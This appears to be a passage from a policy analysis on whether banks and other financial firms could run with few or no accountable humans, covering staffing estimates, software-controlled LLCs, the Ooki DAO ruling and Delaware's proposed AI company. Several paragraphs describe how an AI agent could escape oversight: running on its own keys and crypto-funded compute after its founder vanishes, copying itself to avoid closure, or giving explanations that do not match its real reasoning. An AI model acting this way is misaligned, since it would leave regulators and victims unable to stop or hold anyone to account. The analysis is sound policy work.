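The figure of 79 is probably too low. Software resolves the easy questions first, so the remaining ones take longer. If they took 15 minutes each instead of eight, the bank would need 90 people. A high resolution rate can also include customers who gave up. DECTA's *AI in banking apps* reports a survey about blocked payments in which half of users had to go on to a human and 14.9% never got a real resolution. None of these numbers is a neutral measurement, because DECTA and Glia sell services to banks and bunq's figure comes from a press release.

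The complaint rate matters much less. Monzo's *Complaints data* shows 2.39 complaints per 1,000 banking and credit card accounts, while Metro Bank's *Complaints data* shows 3.99 for the second half of 2025. Starling Bank and TSB fall between them, at about 3.1. Moving from the lowest of these rates to the highest would add only five employees.

The call centre figure is based on the bank keeping three people to supervise the supplier. The Irish subsidiary would need two executives, one person in charge of risk and compliance, a head of audit and another chair before it had any customers.

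Monzo employed an average of 4,674 people in the year to March 2026, while its customers grew from 12.2 million to 15.2 million. Using the midpoint of 13.7 million, that is about 341 employees per million customers, or 234 more than the invented bank has. The difference has three parts:

- About 93 come from the resolution rate. With Monzo's rate, the invented bank would need 200 people instead of 107.
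- Another 103 work in business and technology, where Monzo has 133 people per million customers and the invented bank has 30.
- The remaining 38 work in customer operations. Monzo has 208 per million customers, compared with 170 at the invented bank after the change in resolution rate.

Monzo also spent £53.2m on outsourced customer operations. If each outside worker cost £40,000, that would pay for 1,330 more people and bring customer operations to about 305 people per million customers. At Monzo's resolution rate, the invented bank would need that many only if its customers got in touch about four times a year instead of twice. The assumption of two contacts may be too low, in which case 148 employees would be a better estimate than 107, even with software that resolves 80% of contacts.

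The allowance of 30 people for everything except case work may also be too low. Much of a bank's engineering and compliance work does not grow in proportion to its customers, so a bank with one million customers would normally need more of these staff per customer than Monzo. Monzo does have work that the invented bank avoids, because it builds its own banking platform, sells investments and pensions, and was preparing to launch in Ireland. But the invented bank could manage with 30 only if it kept its products simple and its software supplier and coding agents did most of the engineering.

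## Whether a financial firm could operate with no accountable human

Some American advisers can lawfully operate with one person, but no bank, broker or asset manager in the UK, the US or the EU could keep its licence without a human accountable for it. An unlicensed business can come closer to operating without one. In 2023, an American court decided a case about a trading platform whose founders said they had given up control of it.

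### Companies under software control

UK companies and Delaware corporations need human directors. If a UK company loses its last human director, the government can order it to appoint another within one to three months. If a Delaware corporation loses its last director, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, which hears company cases, to order an election.

UK directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. If a founder appointed a human director to approve whatever the AI proposed, and that director signed everything unread, the director would probably breach both duties.

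An American limited liability company (LLC) offers more freedom because it does not need a board. Its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that settles how the company runs. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that software could control such a company indefinitely. It would work roughly like this:

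1. A founder forms an LLC and writes an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the software's decisions.
2. The founder gives the company some money and withdraws, which leaves it with no members.
3. A model law that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But this rule is not on the law's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so the agreement can switch it off.
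4. Other states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so the founder needs only one permissive state.

The company could then own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer if someone sued it. The company would be the legal person, and the software would merely control it. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) calls this arrangement legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it".

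Critics have attacked both the result and the legal reasoning. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) accepts that software can control a company and argues that this makes AI much more dangerous. LoPucki expects such companies to do best at crime because they have no human controller to imprison. Governments would struggle to stop them, since regulators often do not know who controls registered companies, and a company can move to a more lenient jurisdiction.

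Others expect courts to block the arrangement because it is too unlike anything the law has dealt with before. Bayern rejects this objection in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). In the Cambridge Blog interview *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he added that regulators would find it very hard to prevent these companies, and that new laws in Vermont and Wyoming came close to protecting them.

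Bayern reads the model law carefully, but he concedes that the gap may be an oversight, and a judge might treat it as one. Under Delaware's own LLC law, a company without members normally dissolves unless someone takes the last member's place. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that the "human touches" in the state's rules would probably stop an AI agent from starting an LLC, according to GovTech.

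Even if Bayern is right, a company without humans could invest only its own money. It could not register with the SEC to manage anyone else's, because it would have nobody to name as its chief compliance officer.

### The Ooki DAO

In 2019, an American company called bZeroX launched the bZx Protocol, software on the Ethereum blockchain that let anyone with a digital wallet bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held "administrator keys", which let it change the code, pause trading and control the funds held in the protocol.

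In August 2021, bZeroX handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by voting with digital tokens. The group later renamed itself the Ooki DAO. Kyle Kistner, one of the two founders, said publicly that regulators could demand nothing because "we've given it all to the community", according to DWT's *CFTC Takes Aim at DAO Members in bZeroX Settlement* (2022). The platform ran as before and kept charging fees, still without a licence or checks on its customers' identities.

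The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2022), which regulates American derivatives markets, fined bZeroX and its founders $250,000 and sued the DAO. The CFTC held the founders liable for the company's violations because they had controlled the company, and for the DAO's violations because they had actively taken part in the DAO. Skadden's *CFTC Settles Claims* (2022) points out that, under the order, any token holder who votes can be personally liable.

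The CFTC could not find anyone to accept the court papers. It posted them in the website's help chat box and an online forum instead, and the court accepted this, according to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. The judge called this a "strategic decision" and ruled against the DAO in June 2023 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023).

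The law applies to any "person", which includes an association. The judge found that the token holders had formed an association and that they controlled the platform because they controlled the keys. He therefore did not have to decide whether software can be responsible. He ordered the DAO to stop breaking the law and to pay $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. He also ordered the removal of its website, since this might be the only way to give his order any effect.

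The Ooki decision was apparently the first ruling that a DAO can be liable as an entity, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023). It is a fairly weak precedent because the DAO did not contest the case, although four outside groups filed objections. The ruling also did not make any token holder pay personally, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

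### How regulators find the people

Investigators usually start with the founders, who have often advertised the project under their own names. They can then look for the people who hold the keys, vote on changes, collect the fees or run the website. UK law also recognises "shadow directors", people whose instructions a company's directors usually follow. A founder who resigned but kept telling the human director what to do could still owe a director's duties.

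Private lawsuits can reach further than regulators. After a hacker stole about $55m from the bZx Protocol in 2021, customers sued the founders and some investors who held its tokens. In March 2023, a federal judge in San Diego let a negligence claim proceed that treated token holders as partners in a business. Partners are normally liable for all of a business's debts, so an investor with a few tokens could in theory owe far more than the tokens were worth.

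Software is hardest to control when nobody can change its code. Parts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, could not be changed. In November 2024, an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on those parts because nobody owned them. But in August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the service's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

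AI agents can now do more of a manager's work than these fixed programs could. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees. Crypto projects have also put agents in charge of trading. But somebody still has to create the agent, fund it and find it customers. No court or regulator appears to have accepted an agent as the responsible party in that person's place.

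An anonymous founder could make the regulator's job much harder by giving an agent its own keys and an openly available model, letting it pay for rented computers in cryptocurrency, and then disappearing. Regulators could still press the companies that host the agent, the registrar of its web address and the exchanges that convert its cryptocurrency into dollars. They could probably cut the agent off from most ordinary customers, but they might never recover the money it had already lost.

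### What could replace an accountable person

Reformers have suggested five main substitutes for accountable people. A good substitute would have to compensate victims, deter misconduct and let someone stop the system.

| Substitute | Compensates victims? | Deters misconduct? | Lets someone stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood for AI | Up to the AI's own assets | Weakly | Only if a court can reach its computers or money |
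| A licence for the system | No | Yes, for the developer | Yes, if its hosts obey the regulator |
| Compulsory insurance or a bond | Up to the policy limit | If the price reflects the risk | Only if the insurer insists on it |
| Strict liability for owners | Up to the owner's wealth | Yes, if the owner is rich and easy to find | The owner has a reason to keep an off switch |
| Higher capital | Up to the capital | Yes, for the shareholders | No |

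The case for giving AI systems **legal personhood** assumes that the law needs only a party that owns assets and can be sued. A company already does both, so AI personhood would add little except to remove the people behind the company.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why legal personhood for AI entities could leave victims worse off, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many entities with very little money in each. If a business with $10m of capital becomes 100 entities with $100,000 each, customers who lose $1m through a fault at one entity can recover only $100,000. Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital does not solve this problem.

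*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could also escape accountability by copying themselves. A court might close one company, and the same software could be running another the next morning. Banning a person from the industry works better because people cannot copy themselves.

**A licence for the system** depends on a regulator being able to judge software much as it judges a candidate for a senior post. Software is in some ways easier to judge, since an examiner can test it on a million simulated loan applications. The regulator could also suspend every copy at once if it found a fault. But a licence covers only the version that the regulator tested, so a supplier that updates its model six times a year would need six more tests each year. The same model may also behave well at one lender and badly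 at another that gives it different instructions. Mills wants the UK regulator to learn to assess AI models itself without becoming a body that certifies them.

**Compulsory insurance** depends on insurers charging more for dangerous systems and refusing to cover the worst ones. The UK has already chosen this approach for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the victim of a crash first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In FinTech Global's *What decisions can machines be allowed to make?*, Areg Nzsdejan, who runs the compliance software company Cardamon, said humans must remain accountable until an AI company takes on insurance and becomes liable.

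Cars crash mostly one at a time, whereas AI systems may fail together. If 1,000 financial firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $10m claim, and their failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $100m every year. If they all use the same model, it may pay nothing for decades and then $10bn at once. The average cost is the same, but very few insurers could survive a $10bn loss in one year. Zucca makes the same point about shared models, and adds that the developer, who could fix the fault, currently pays for only a small part of the harm. A bond, which is money the firm deposits in advance, avoids the risk that the insurer will fail but ties up the firm's cash.

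**Strict liability** makes owners pay for harm even if they were not careless. The rationale is that whoever profits from a system is best placed to make it safe. It is probably the strongest deterrent of the five, as long as the owner has enough to lose. An owner with $1m whose system could cost customers $50m could cover only 2% of that loss.

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new rules that make software developers strictly liable for defective products. The rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so they would not help someone whose AI adviser lost their savings.

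**Higher capital** could replace careful supervision only if it were enough to cover the firm's mistakes. At a capital cost of 10% a year, the $128,000 that a small hedge fund firm spends on each employee would pay for about $1.28m of extra capital. This might cover a few bookkeeping mistakes, but not the loss of a $50m fund. Extra capital also would not stop a malfunctioning system, and Knight Capital's software lost about $10m a minute.

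Combining the substitutes would work better than any one of them alone. A firm could have enough capital for small losses, insurance for large ones and a custodian with the power to freeze its accounts. The custodian would need staff who knew when to freeze them, so the arrangement would still depend on people at another company.

### What governments have done

A draft Delaware law, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), combines several of these ideas. It would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would manage. AICs could operate only in a 30-month test under a state committee. An existing Delaware business would apply and become the AIC's sole owner. It would have to prove that both companies had enough capital, name an individual as its contact, and swear that it could shut the agent down.

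*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), written by two of the plan's supporters, explains that the owner would lose its protection from the AIC's debts if it failed to provide enough capital or used the company for fraud. The plan therefore does fairly well on all three tests, but mainly because another company is behind the agent.

The plan excludes banking, so it would not produce a bank without humans. A state also cannot waive federal rules for brokers and advisers. Other criticisms concern how Delaware would run the test. According to Quinn, many of the records companies submit would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that the official who would run the programme promoted it with the founder of Norm Ai, the company leading its development. As of 19 November 2026, nobody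 had introduced the draft bill in the legislature.

In May 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill that would create a category of company for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

Other governments have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying it. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider making advanced robots "electronic persons", but by 2020 it had decided that AI should not have legal personality. In the UK, Mills notes that AI systems cannot be sued or prosecuted and recommends keeping named managers accountable while the debate about legal personality continues.

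### The case for and against a human minimum

Supporters of a human minimum argue that only people can suffer losses that a firm cannot cover. Mills believes that personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise pursue growth above all else and treat fines as a business expense. A profit-seeking AI agent might treat fines the same way, and more consistently than a human would. If a breach earned $5m and carried a 10% chance of a $20m fine, the expected fine would be only $2m, but a manager who also risked a ban might refuse to commit the breach.

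Investigators can also question a person. They can read an AI agent's logs and ask it for an explanation, but the explanation may not match what caused its decision. Humans give false explanations too, but they can be prosecuted for lying, and they may know things the logs don't contain, such as who refused to pay for a test. Alex Mercer of Zeidler Group, a law firm for asset managers, told FinTech Global that firms will keep human approvals until regulators accept an AI system as the party at fault.

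The most practical objection to requiring a minimum number of human staff is that people cost money. One employee at $128,000 a year would cost a $10m fund 1.28% of its assets, but a $1bn fund only about 0.01%. The requirement therefore protects large firms from small competitors. Bayern suggests that a software-controlled business might offer lower prices because it would not need to make a profit for anyone.

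Requiring a firm to have a minimum number of accountable people can also produce scapegoats, who are blamed for the failures of an automated system they had little control over. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". This is a weak argument against having accountable people in general, because the law can require the firm to give them power over the system.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would push AI-run businesses offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They have an interest in the alternative to a ban, but the risk is real. Still, American courts can reach a business that moves abroad if it wants American customers. In the Ooki case, the judge found he had jurisdiction because the platform served users in the United States, and its founders and some of its voters had acted there. A firm that wants pension funds as clients also needs a bank, an auditor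 and a custodian, and few of these would deal with an anonymous agent.

The case for requiring at least one person is strong for any firm that holds other people's money. One salary is small compared with the possible losses, and none of the substitutes provides someone who understands the system and can be held accountable for it. The case is much weaker for a small company that trades only its own money through a broker whose staff can stop its orders, since the company's owners would bear most of the losses. If regulators want to test a financial firm with no staff, such a company would be the safest place to start.
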